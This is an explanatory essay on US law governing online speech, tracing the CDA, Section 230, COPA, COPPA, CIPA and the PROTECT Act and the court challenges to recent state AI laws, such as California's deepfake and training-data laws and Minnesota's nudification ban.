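The Court deleted the words "or indecent" from the statute's first crime but left the ban on sending obscenity to minors in place. The photographer Barbara Nitke later challenged the act's remaining obscenity rules. She lost in 2005, and the Supreme Court affirmed the next year. Congress rewrote the surviving text in 2003 so that it covered only obscenity and child pornography. The Exon amendment therefore survived only in a narrower form, without its core.

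### Section 230

The Cox and Wyden plan became Section 230, which the ACLU had not challenged. It was a response to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an online service that removed offensive posts from its message boards. A brokerage firm sued Prodigy over an anonymous post, and the judge held that because the company screened content, it was as responsible for the posts as a newspaper is for its articles. An earlier ruling had protected CompuServe, a rival that did no screening. A company that tried to clean up its service therefore took on more legal risk than one that ignored the problem.

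Section 230 removed that risk by not treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what others post, and by protecting it from liability for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in 2025 that Congress hoped this would speed up the development of filters for parents.

The first protection mattered more than the second. In November 1997, five months after *Reno*, a federal appeals court held that America Online was not liable for defamatory posts even after a victim had told the company about them, and other courts followed. Section 230 became the legal basis for sites built on users' posts, from reviews to social media, although its sponsors had presented it mainly as a family measure. As recently as 2025, a federal judge relied on it to strike down a California law on election deepfakes.

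Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 with a law known as FOSTA. Victims of sex trafficking can now bring some federal claims against websites, and states can prosecute sites for conduct that would violate the federal trafficking law. FOSTA also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. Craigslist closed its personal ads section within days of the final vote. But by 2021, Congress's auditors found that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once, partly because they could already rely on older laws. The amendment changed companies' behavior mostly by making them fear liability.

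Section 230 is durable. It is nearly 31 years old, its core protection still applies, and judges use it often. The government spends almost nothing to enforce it because defendants raise it themselves.

### COPA as an answer to Reno

Congress tried again with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which President Clinton signed on October 21, 1998. Its drafters worked through the objections in *Reno* one by one:

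- The CDA had covered almost all online speech. COPA covered only the World Wide Web, and only people in the business of posting such material for profit.
- Congress had not defined "indecent". COPA replaced it with material "harmful to minors" and gave that phrase a three-part definition, adapted from the Supreme Court's own test for obscenity.
- The CDA had no exception for worthwhile material. COPA exempted anything with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors.
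- The CDA had protected everyone under 18. COPA protected those under 17, the age limit in a New York law that the Court had upheld in 1968.
- The maximum prison term fell from two years to six months, with a fine of $50,000.

Congressional committees also wrote reports on the bill this time, and the act set up an expert commission to compare ways of protecting children. Like the CDA, COPA made it a crime to post the material openly, and checking visitors' ages with a credit card or adult access code was only a defence the accused could raise.

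### Ten years in court

The ACLU and a group of website operators sued the day after Clinton signed COPA. In November 1998 Judge Lowell Reed, in Philadelphia, issued a temporary order blocking the act just before it was due to take effect. He replaced it with a preliminary injunction in February 1999, mainly because he thought filtering software might protect children just as well without burdening adults.

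The appeals court agreed with the result in 2000 but gave a different reason. COPA required jurors to apply "contemporary community standards", and a website's operator cannot control which communities see its pages. The court thought every site would therefore have to meet the standards of the strictest community in the country. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that this problem was not enough by itself to invalidate the act. It sent the case back and left the injunction in place, and in 2003 the appeals court ruled against COPA again on much broader grounds.

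In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), five Supreme Court justices kept the injunction and returned to Judge Reed's original point about filters, but they did not decide whether COPA was constitutional. The majority wanted a full trial with up-to-date evidence because Reed had made his findings five years earlier, and the number of computers hosting internet content had since grown from 36.7 million to 233.1 million. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the government could still win at trial if it proved that COPA was the least restrictive way to protect children.

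To prepare for trial, the government demanded records from Google and other search companies in 2005 to measure how much pornography their users could find and how well filters blocked it. Google fought the demand, and a judge made it hand over only a sample of web addresses, with no search queries. The trial took about four weeks in the autumn of 2006. In March 2007 Judge Reed issued a permanent injunction, finding that filters generally block about 95 percent of sexually explicit material. The appeals court affirmed his decision in 2008, and on January 21, 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

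The litigation over COPA ended ten years and three months after Clinton signed the act, and nobody was ever prosecuted under it. One small part of COPA did take effect and is still law. It amended Section 230 to require internet providers to tell new customers that parental control tools are available. The ACLU had not challenged that part.

### The argument over filters

In 2004 both sides accepted strict scrutiny, which required the government to show that COPA was the least restrictive means of protecting children. Kennedy argued that filters were less restrictive because they work on the family's computer. With filters, adults without children never have to identify themselves, parents can turn the filter off, and nobody risks prison for publishing.

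He also thought filters might work better. A witness had estimated that 40 percent of the material came from overseas, where COPA would have little effect, and American sites could move abroad to avoid it. Filters can also screen e-mail. The expert commission that Congress had created in COPA also rated filters as more effective. It gave them 7.4 when the internet provider ran them and 6.5 when they ran on a home computer, compared with 5.9 for adult identification checks and 5.5 for credit card checks.

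Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented with Rehnquist and O'Connor, thought Kennedy was making the wrong comparison. Families could already buy filters when Congress passed COPA, and children were still seeing pornography, so Breyer thought the Court should ask how much COPA would add to the protection filters already gave. He also thought filters had serious defects. A program that searched for words could not tell an obscene picture from the Venus de Milo. Filters cost about $40, did nothing when a child visited a friend with more lenient parents, and blocked harmless sites. The ACLU itself had told Congress that they blocked pages about Quakers.

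Some invented figures show how both sides could be right. Suppose that the 40 percent foreign share is correct, that filters catch 90 percent of pornography, that half of families use them, and that COPA's age checks work perfectly on American sites but not at all on foreign ones. Filters alone then stop 45 percent of the material, and adding COPA raises the figure to 78 percent, which is the gain Breyer had in mind. But if the government persuaded nine families in ten to use filters, filters alone would stop 81 percent, while COPA alone would stop 60 percent. Kennedy had this kind of comparison in mind, because he counted government efforts to encourage filters as an available alternative.

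Breyer objected that a judge can always imagine a well-funded programme that works better than the law in front of him. Kennedy answered that if the court only asked whether a law adds something, almost any restriction on speech would pass. Both points are sound. The outcome depended on the burden of proof, which fell on the government, and the government had brought no evidence of how often filters failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* draws a similarly limited lesson, that age checks did not appear to be the least restrictive method when the Court decided these cases, which left open what a court might find later.

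Breyer also wrote that Congress had read *Reno* carefully, used the Court's own language and tried to meet every criticism, and he asked, "What else was Congress supposed to do?"

### Other legal forms

The same spending bill that contained COPA also contained the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA. COPPA requires commercial websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information, if they are aimed at children under 13 or know they are dealing with one. Unlike COPA, it does not restrict what anyone may publish.

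Congress wrote the main duties and told the Federal Trade Commission to fill in the details. The agency's first rule took effect in 2000. The agency updated it in 2013 to cover photographs, location data and identifiers that track a device across sites, and again in 2025 to tighten limits on sharing and keeping children's data. State attorneys general can also sue. Google agreed to pay $170 million in 2019 over data that YouTube had collected from children, and the games company Epic agreed to pay $275 million in 2022.

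COPPA has had less effect on general-audience services. They have to act only if they actually know that a user is under 13, so many ban younger children in their terms and accept whatever birth date a child types in, which protects the company better than the child. COPPA is durable, but its effect on conduct is uneven.

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which Clinton signed in December 2000, set conditions on federal funding. Schools and public libraries that want certain subsidies for internet access must install filters that block obscene images and, for minors, harmful ones. Librarians may switch a filter off for an adult with a lawful purpose. Library associations sued, and in 2002 a three-judge court struck down the conditions on libraries. The Supreme Court reversed in 2003 by six votes to three. Four justices reasoned that libraries have always chosen what to stock,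 and that Congress may decide what its money pays for. The other two in the majority relied more on how easily an adult could have the filter turned off.

A library that objects to CIPA can refuse the subsidy, although a poor library may find that hard. The case also helped to defeat COPA, because Kennedy cited it a year later to show that the government had lawful ways to promote filters.

Congress had less success at first with computer-generated images. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the ban on child sexual abuse material to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, even if no child was involved. Most appeals courts upheld it, and prosecutors used it for several years before the Supreme Court struck down that provision in 2002. Earlier rulings had allowed the ban on real images because producing them harms a child, and a purely virtual image has no such victim.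 The majority also worried that the wording could cover serious films in which adult actors play teenagers.

A year later Congress passed the PROTECT Act. It narrowed the definition to computer images that are "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor, and in most cases let defendants escape conviction by proving that no real child was involved. It also criminalized offering or requesting material as real child pornography, and separately banned obscene images of minors, including drawings. In 2008 the Supreme Court upheld the section on offers and requests 7–2. The act's wording does not depend on how an image is made, so it covers realistic output from AI systems that did not exist in 2003.

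| Law | Legal form | Enforcer | Main challenge | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDA indecency provisions (1996) | Crime of sending or displaying material | Federal prosecutors | Free speech | Supreme Court struck them down in 1997 |
| Section 230 (1996) | Shield against lawsuits | Defendants invoke it in court | Disputes over its scope | In force; Congress narrowed it in 2018 |
| Ban on virtual images (1996) | Crime | Federal prosecutors | Free speech | Supreme Court struck it down in 2002 |
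| COPA (1998) | Crime, with age checks as a defence | Federal prosecutors | Free speech | Never enforced; permanent injunction in 2007 |
| COPPA (1998) | Duty to get consent before collecting data | FTC and state attorneys general | None that succeeded | In force; FTC has updated the rule twice |
| CIPA (2000) | Condition on subsidies | Agencies that pay the subsidies | Free speech | Supreme Court upheld it in 2003 |
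| PROTECT Act image provisions (2003) | Crimes with narrower definitions | Federal prosecutors | Free speech | In force; Supreme Court upheld the section on offers in 2008 |
| Texas H.B. 1181 (2023) | Duty to check ages, with civil penalties | State attorney general | Free speech | Supreme Court upheld it in 2025 |

Criminal penalties made it harder for a law to survive, but not impossible, since the PROTECT Act also creates crimes. Its narrower provisions mostly cover speech that courts already left unprotected, such as obscenity and offers of illegal material. The CDA and COPA tried to protect children by restricting speech that adults had a right to see. COPPA and CIPA avoided most of this conflict because neither makes it a crime to publish anything.

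### A Texas law that resembles COPA

In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law, H.B. 1181, that Justice Elena Kagan called a "near-twin" of COPA. The law covers commercial websites if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors, and it defines that material by adapting the same obscenity test that COPA used. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each day of violation, and up to $250,000 more if minors get access as a result.

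In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, upheld Texas's age-check law under intermediate scrutiny and had to explain why COPA had faced a stricter test. His main answer was that COPA worked as a ban. A prosecutor had only to allege that someone had posted the forbidden material for profit, so even a site with flawless age checks could be charged and would then have to prove its defence at trial. Under the Texas law, the missing age check is itself the violation, and the state has to prove it.

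Kagan, who dissented, thought this difference was tiny and would matter only when a jury found the evidence about age checks evenly balanced. She also argued that the Court's earlier cases had applied strict scrutiny to any law that singled out speech for its content, whether the law burdened that speech or banned it.

Her argument about precedent is stronger, but the difference may matter more to a website than she acknowledged. The threat of prosecution can silence a cautious publisher even if the publisher would win at trial. Kennedy made that point against COPA in 2004, in an opinion that Thomas joined.

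The majority gave two more reasons for not treating the COPA decision as final. The government had conceded in 2004 that strict scrutiny applied, so nobody had argued the point. The internet had also changed. When Judge Reed made his first findings in 1999, two in five American households had internet access, mostly through slow dial-up lines. By 2024, 95 percent of American teenagers had access to a smartphone.

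*Paxton* makes it hard to argue that COPA was doomed from the start. If Thomas is right about the difference between the laws, Congress could have fixed COPA's main fault by making the failure to check ages part of the offence. If Kagan is right that the laws are almost the same, COPA failed because it reached the Court twenty years too early. Either way, the Constitution did not rule out what Congress was trying to do. Even in 2004, four of the nine justices would have upheld COPA as written.

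The ruling did not lift the injunction against COPA, and the majority said that the older decisions remain precedents. It also concerns material that states may lawfully keep from children, so its reasoning is harder to apply to laws that restrict other speech, including most of what a chatbot might write.

Unlike COPA, H.B. 1181 has already affected what companies do. Kagan noted that one major operator had left Texas, and that the trial judge had put the cost of age checks at $40,000 or more per 100,000 visitors. Easley (2026), in *Screening Speech*, estimates that compliance could cost the industry tens of millions of dollars a year. When the Court ruled, at least 21 other states had similar laws.

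### Gestures or honest attempts

Judging by the votes, the CDA looks like position-taking. The amendment came up on the Senate floor without a hearing, and few senators wanted to defend a vote that looked like support for pornography. Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, said in June 1995 that it violated free speech, yet the following February the House passed the telecommunications bill with the indecency provisions in it. Congress also included a fast route to the Supreme Court, which was sensible if members wanted a quick answer but also let them vote for a popular ban and leave the hard choice to judges. Dwyer made a similar complaint about the Clean Air Act.

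Exon himself does not fit the theory. He had announced before the Senate vote that he would not run again in 1996, so the amendment could not help him win re-election. He had also introduced an earlier version in the previous Congress, and the defences in his proposal followed the phone law that appeals courts had upheld. His legal reasoning was wrong, but in 1995 the Supreme Court had not yet decided a case about the internet. The amendment was probably a sincere proposal that many of his colleagues backed because it was easy to support.

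The case for good faith is stronger for COPA, because its drafters thoroughly revised the defeated law. But in October 1998 the Justice Department warned the House Commerce Committee that the bill raised serious constitutional questions and might take prosecutors away from more important cases. Congress passed it anyway, as part of a spending bill that members could hardly reject. The department then defended the act for a decade under two presidents, but this is little evidence of Congress's motives, because government lawyers usually defend federal statutes whatever they think of them.

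Congress passed no replacement for COPA in the decade after the litigation ended in 2009, even though the 2004 opinion had said that a better-supported law might be upheld. The new age-check laws began in the states, with Louisiana in 2022. Legislators who cared mainly about the result would probably have tried again sooner, though the legal doctrine of the time gave them little encouragement.

The "Dot Kids" law of 2002 better fits the definition of a symbolic law. It reserved part of the .us domain for websites suitable for children under 13. In 2004 the Supreme Court listed it among the alternatives that might restrict speech less than COPA, and no court blocked it. Few websites joined, and the Commerce Department suspended the children's section in 2012.

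## How courts have treated AI laws

Opponents have challenged at least seven state AI laws in court since 2024. By December 2026, courts had blocked three and refused to block three others. Colorado's legislature replaced the seventh, the state's AI Act, a month after xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued over it. Free speech was the main argument in most of these cases, as it had been against the CDA and COPA, but courts decided several based on Section 230 or on how long the plaintiff had waited to sue.

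### How a company blocks a law before anyone enforces it

A company can challenge a new law in federal court without first breaking it, by suing the official who would enforce it, usually the state's attorney general. The company must show standing, which means a real injury that the court could prevent. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a threatened injury is enough if the plaintiff plans to do something that the law arguably forbids and faces a credible risk of enforcement. A trade group can sue on behalf of members who meet this test.

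A company can bring an as-applied challenge, a facial challenge or, as often happens, both. The 2024 *Moody* decision made facial challenges harder because the judge must first work out everything the law covers.

COPA's trial began eight years after the president signed the act, so a company that wants relief soon also asks for a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The company has to show that:

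- it will probably win the case;
- it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, which money could not later repair;
- the order would spare it more hardship than it would cause the state;
- the order would serve the public interest.

This test favours plaintiffs who bring free speech claims. The Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable, and judges usually add that the public gains nothing from an unconstitutional law. A plaintiff who shows that its claim is likely to succeed therefore tends to meet the rest of the test. If the law takes effect within days, the company can also ask for a temporary restraining order, which lasts a few weeks at most.

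Either side can appeal at once. The appeals court can suspend the law, or the injunction, while it considers the case, and the losing side can then ask the Supreme Court for emergency relief. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions so that a federal judge can protect the plaintiffs but generally cannot stop the government from applying a policy to everyone else. A state that loses to one company may therefore still be able to enforce the law against that company's competitors.

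### California's election deepfake laws

Christopher Kohls makes political parody videos under the name Mr Reagan. In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice made absurd remarks about her candidacy. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and on September 17 he signed two bills on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, the institute's timeline of the case.

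AB 2839 prohibited realistic but false recordings of candidates, election officials or voting equipment if they were likely to hurt a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such a recording could sue for damages. Parody was legal only with a disclaimer. Judge John Mendez issued a preliminary injunction on October 2, 2024, and the state did not appeal. He made the injunction permanent on August 29, 2025.

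In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California applied strict scrutiny to AB 2839 for three reasons. The law regulated speech by its subject, since it covered only elections. It discriminated by viewpoint, since it banned fakes that made a candidate look worse but not fakes that made the candidate look better. It also treated speakers differently, since candidates could post fakes of themselves if they added a disclaimer. California compared the banned fakes to defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment mostly does not protect. Mendez rejected the comparison because defamation requires actual harm to a reputation and fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely.

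The judge accepted that deepfakes can influence voters and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. The law failed because the state had narrower options. It could have covered only lies about when and where to vote, let only candidates harmed by a fake sue, or paid to educate the public. The state's expert had testified that fakes spread too fast for anyone to correct them. The plaintiffs' expert replied that crowdsourced fact-checking, such as Community Notes on X, already worked on a large scale. Neither side proved much about which remedy works better, but strict scrutiny put the burden of proof on the state, as it had in the argument over filters and COPA.

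California also relied on *Moody*, arguing that AB 2839 had enough valid applications to survive a facial challenge. Mendez answered that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time it is applied. If other courts agree, *Moody* will give such laws little protection. Mendez also found the law too vague, partly because the state could not say whether Kohls's Harris video would have violated it.

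AB 2655 required online platforms with at least a million users in California to let users report deceptive election content, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label content that met the law's definition. Candidates and officials could sue platforms over decisions they thought were wrong. Mendez ruled against the law on August 5, 2025, because Section 230 preempted all of it, and he did not reach the free speech arguments. Deciding whether to remove or label a user's post is what a publisher does, and Section 230 shields platforms from liability as publishers.

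California appealed. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed by the owner of the platform X, summarises and rebuts the state's main arguments. California says that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial choice, and that a platform's duty is simply to obey a statute. X Corp. replies that someone still has to judge whether each video meets the law's definition, and that any state could escape Section 230 if a duty to obey the law were enough. The second reply seems right, because California's argument would leave platforms protected from ordinary lawsuits but not from state statutes, and Section 230 expressly covers state laws.

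The permanent injunction against AB 2655 protects only X and the video platform Rumble, but California has also agreed not to enforce the law against other services that Section 230 covers. The law therefore remains on the books but binds almost nobody.

California could respond to the ruling against AB 2839 by passing a narrower law about false voting information. But if the ruling against AB 2655 stands, the state could not require platforms to remove users' posts, however it worded the law, because only Congress can change Section 230. California would have to regulate the people who make the fakes instead.

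### Minnesota's election deepfake law

Minnesota passed a law in 2023 that makes it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election in order to influence the result. Kohls also sued over this law on September 27, 2024, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. The case involved the same kind of video but had the opposite outcome.

In January 2025 the district court refused an injunction. It held that Kohls lacked standing because he labelled his videos as parody, so no reasonable viewer would take them for real and the law did not cover them. Franson had standing, but she had waited about sixteen months after the law passed, and the delay suggested her harm was not urgent. An appeals court upheld the refusal that August. In California, by contrast, the state had said a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, which helped Kohls show that the law threatened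 him.

In the Minnesota case, one of the state's experts, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, used ChatGPT to help write his statement and cited articles that did not exist. The judge excluded the statement but still ruled for the state.

The ruling did not resolve whether the law is constitutional. X Corp. filed its own challenge in April 2025, based on Section 230 as well as free speech.

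### California's training data law

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. xAI argued that the law compels it to speak, destroys the value of its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow.

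Early in 2026, the district court refused to block the law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge accepted that a dataset might be a trade secret but wanted xAI to identify what set its own apart from general knowledge in the field. A company has to describe a secret in some detail to win this argument, and xAI had described its data only in general terms. The free speech claim came closer to succeeding, but the judge thought the law would probably pass intermediate scrutiny, the test he applied after treating the summaries as commercial speech, meaning speech connected with selling a product.

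xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Both sides want the appeals court to apply a different test. xAI asks for strict scrutiny. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026) and wants an easier test, close to rational-basis review. The Supreme Court created that test in 1985, in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, for rules that make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell.

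Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the disclosure duties in the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The lawyers and campaigners it quotes oppose xAI but think this outcome is unlikely. If California wins, a decision that adopts the easier test would make disclosure laws hard to challenge in the western states, while one that keeps intermediate scrutiny would leave each new law to be argued on its own evidence.

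xAI's best precedent from the same appeals court is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided in 2024. It concerned another California law, AB 587, which required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these reports probably compelled the companies to state opinions on contested political questions. AB 2013 asks for duller information, such as where datasets came from, when the developer collected them and whether they contain copyrighted material. A developer may want to keep those facts private, but they are facts.

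### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's other contested law, HF 1606, bars websites and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts when the original photo did not show them. The state can seek penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously and the House with one dissenting vote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The law took effect on August 1, 2026.

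According to the *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* page on AI Challenge Watch, which tracks lawsuits over state AI laws, xAI sued on July 27 and asked for emergency relief two days later. On July 31 Judge Donovan Frank refused a restraining order because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. On September 4 he refused a preliminary injunction, mainly for the same reason. He also held that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

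Frank gave weight to the legislature's vote and to the financial and psychological harm such images do to the people in them. But he called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI had told him it would suspend features for users in Minnesota to avoid fines. If it did, the law changed a large company's conduct within weeks of taking effect, whatever the courts decide about the law.

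xAI appealed the same day, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the law on hold while it considers the case. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The judges must have thought xAI's case had some strength, but nobody outside the court knows whether they disagreed with Frank about the delay, the harm or the First Amendment.

The order may also be narrower than the headlines suggested. xAI had asked the district court to stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI, so other companies may still have to obey it. Victims are not parties to the case, and an order against the attorney general may not stop them from suing for damages.

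On the merits, the parties dispute whether HF 1606 regulates a product or speech. xAI calls it an overbroad, content-based ban on speech. It also says that its image tool, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections" against making nudified pictures, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota used this kind of claim to argue that xAI lacks standing, though a company with good filters could still fear a $500,000 fine each time a filter failed.

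HF 1606 is easier to defend than the ban on virtual child sexual abuse images that the Supreme Court struck down in 2002, because it applies only to images of identifiable people. But HF 1606 restricts a tool as well as the people who misuse it, so courts will ask what lawful images the bill would also prevent.

### Chatbot laws

AI companies do not appear to have challenged any of the companion chatbot laws that states passed in 2025 and 2026. In the best-known chatbot cases, the companies are the defendants. Florida's attorney general, for example, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects lawmakers to draw further subjects for legislation from that suit.

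The content of the laws partly explains why they have drawn so little litigation. A notice that a chatbot is not human is short, factual and hard to dispute, and few companies would want to argue publicly against a duty to respond to users who mention suicide. The law on chatbot speech is also less favourable to companies than one might expect. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the point. If other judges took the same view, companies would lose the easier test that courts apply to facial challenges in free speech cases.

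### Outcomes by type of law

The pattern is clearer when the cases are sorted by what each law does rather than by state. The table also includes two social media laws, because courts have said more about compelled opinions in that area, and a New York law on personalised prices.

| What the law does | Law | Ruling | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits content | California AB 2839 (election deepfakes) | Viewpoint discrimination; fails strict scrutiny | Permanently blocked |
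| Limits content | Minnesota election deepfake law | Injunction refused over standing and delay | In force |
| Makes platforms remove content | California AB 2655 | Section 230 displaces it | Permanently blocked; state appealed |
| Compels opinions | California AB 587 (content policies) | Ninth Circuit found a probable First Amendment violation | Contested reports blocked |
| Compels opinions | Colorado warning labels for social media | Preliminary injunction | Blocked during the case |
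| Requires factual disclosure | California AB 2013 (training data) | Injunction refused | In force; appeal pending |
| Requires factual disclosure | New York law on personalised prices | Suit dismissed in 2025 | In force |
| Bans a product | Minnesota HF 1606 ("nudification") | District court refused an injunction; appeals court granted one | On hold during the appeal |
| Governs the state's own use of AI | Many | No prominent challenge | In force |

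The New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A retail trade group sued, arguing that the notice was misleading and made shops sound sinister. A federal judge in Manhattan dismissed the suit in October 2025, reasoning that the notice was factual and passed the *Zauderer* test.

The Colorado label law shows the limits of what counts as factual disclosure. It required social media sites to show young users messages about how social media affects their health. NetChoice argued that the science was contested and that the state was forcing companies to adopt its position. It won a preliminary injunction in November 2025, shortly before the law was due to take effect, as The Center Square's *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (2025) reports. NetChoice has since brought similar suits over warning laws in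 California and New York.

The line between fact and opinion will be hard to draw for AI safety laws. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not make online services write assessments of how their products might expose children to harmful content, because this required companies to give an opinion about speech. A developer's report on whether its model could help someone build a weapon also involves judgement, but it is about what a product can do, which a regulator can check by testing the model.

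Laws on the government's own use of AI are the least likely to be struck down. A state that limits which software its agencies may buy, or how its police may use facial recognition, does not restrict anyone's speech, and a vendor has no general right to a government contract. The Supreme Court upheld the conditions on library subsidies in the Children's Internet Protection Act for a similar reason.

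Each category has only one or two decisions, so one appeal could change the pattern. Courts refused to block Minnesota's election law without saying whether it was valid, so its place in the table is a poor guide to how courts will treat other limits on content.

### NetChoice's record

Courts have ruled on many more social media and child safety laws than AI laws, usually in cases brought by NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta. Around September 2024, Clark, managing editor of a LexisNexis journal on state legislation, counted ten lawsuits and nine temporary injunctions.

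That count is now out of date. By November 13, 2026, NetChoice's website listed 27 suits in the case list that accompanies *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026). About four of them concern taxes or online marketplaces. In at least 15 of the remaining 23 or so, a court has blocked all or part of a state law at some stage, and several of the others are too new to have a ruling. NetChoice added suits against New York and Vermont later that month, according to *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* (Dickerson, 2026).

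NetChoice won four permanent injunctions in trial courts in 2025, according to its own review of the year (NetChoice, 2025). Three blocked age checks or parental consent rules for social media in Arkansas, Ohio and Louisiana. The fourth let companies in Maryland tell customers that a tax had raised their prices. In 2026 judges blocked a Virginia law on children's social media use and a second attempt at age checks in Arkansas.

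Its record on appeal is much weaker:

- **Mississippi:** the appeals court let an age-check law take effect, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that outcome but wrote that the law was "likely unconstitutional".
- **Florida:** an appeals court suspended the injunction against a 2024 law on children's accounts, so the state can enforce it during the appeal.
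- **California:** the Ninth Circuit let most of a law on personalised feeds take effect. In March 2026 it also narrowed the injunction against the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code, although Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) notes that several of the code's most important provisions remain blocked.
- **Ohio:** in June 2026 an appeals court reversed the permanent injunction. It then put its own ruling on hold to give NetChoice time to go to the Supreme Court, according to NetChoice's *Litigation Center*.

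The group did better in another appeal, in which the court that ruled for Ohio set aside a decision that had allowed Tennessee to enforce its age-check law.

Facial challenges have become harder for NetChoice since *Moody*. In the California ruling of March 2026, the judges reminded it that facial challengers "must clear a high bar", as quoted in EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), and told it what evidence they expect. A judge first blocked Florida's 2021 content moderation law five years ago, and the case is now heading for trial, according to Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt. An early injunction therefore shows that NetChoice won at first, but it is weaker evidence that the law will stay blocked.

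### What share of AI laws do courts block?

The share of AI laws that courts have blocked depends almost entirely on which laws are counted. Courts have blocked three of the seven challenged laws, or 43 percent. Without Colorado's act, which the legislature replaced first, the share is 50 percent. But states have passed about 350 AI laws, based on MultiState's totals for 2024 and 2025 and New York University's count for the first half of 2026. Three out of 350 is slightly under 1 percent.

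Nobody had a reason to sue over many of those 350 laws, such as the ones that set up study groups. Of the 144 laws that MultiState counted for 2025, at most 95 restrict deepfakes or put duties on private companies. If the same proportion held for all 350, about 230 would give a company or a speaker something to object to, and courts would still have blocked only 1.3 percent of them. These figures may miss suits against less prominent laws, so the number of blocked laws is a minimum.

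A 50 percent estimate of the risk to a typical new AI law is too high, because plaintiffs choose to challenge laws that burden them and look weak in court. An estimate of 1 percent is misleadingly low, because many unchallenged laws are recent and some may survive only because nobody enforces them. More than two dozen states regulate election deepfakes, for example, but a satirist in a state that never brings a case has little reason to sue and might lack standing.

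Elon Musk's companies also skew the sample, because xAI or X Corp. sued over five of the seven laws. Kohls had also sued over two of those five, but the other three (AB 2013, HF 1606 and Colorado's act) might never have reached court if Musk had decided to comply. Other large developers have mostly not sued over AI statutes so far, but the litigation rate would rise quickly if they started.

The more useful questions about a particular law are whether any company has enough at stake to sue, and then which row of the table the law belongs in. On present evidence, a challenged law will probably fail if it targets disfavoured political content and survive if it requires disclosure of plain facts about a product.

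### How states reply

States have won about as often by objecting to the plaintiff's timing as by defending the law. Delay helped defeat Franson and, at first, xAI in Minnesota. Kohls, who sued California within minutes, did not face this objection. But the defence works only against a preliminary injunction. A plaintiff who waited too long can still win at trial, and the Eighth Circuit's order of October 2 shows that such a plaintiff may succeed even before trial.

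Early suits are difficult because *Moody* requires evidence about everything a law covers, and little of it exists before the law has been applied. A company that sues the day a law is signed may have too little evidence, but if it spends a year collecting more, a judge may no longer believe the matter is urgent. This helps states, especially when a law has many ordinary applications.

A state can also limit a dispute by reading its law narrowly, as Minnesota did with parody, or by promising not to enforce it against the plaintiff. Both tactics protect the statute but give up some of its effect, and California's agreement over AB 2655 gave up nearly all of it.

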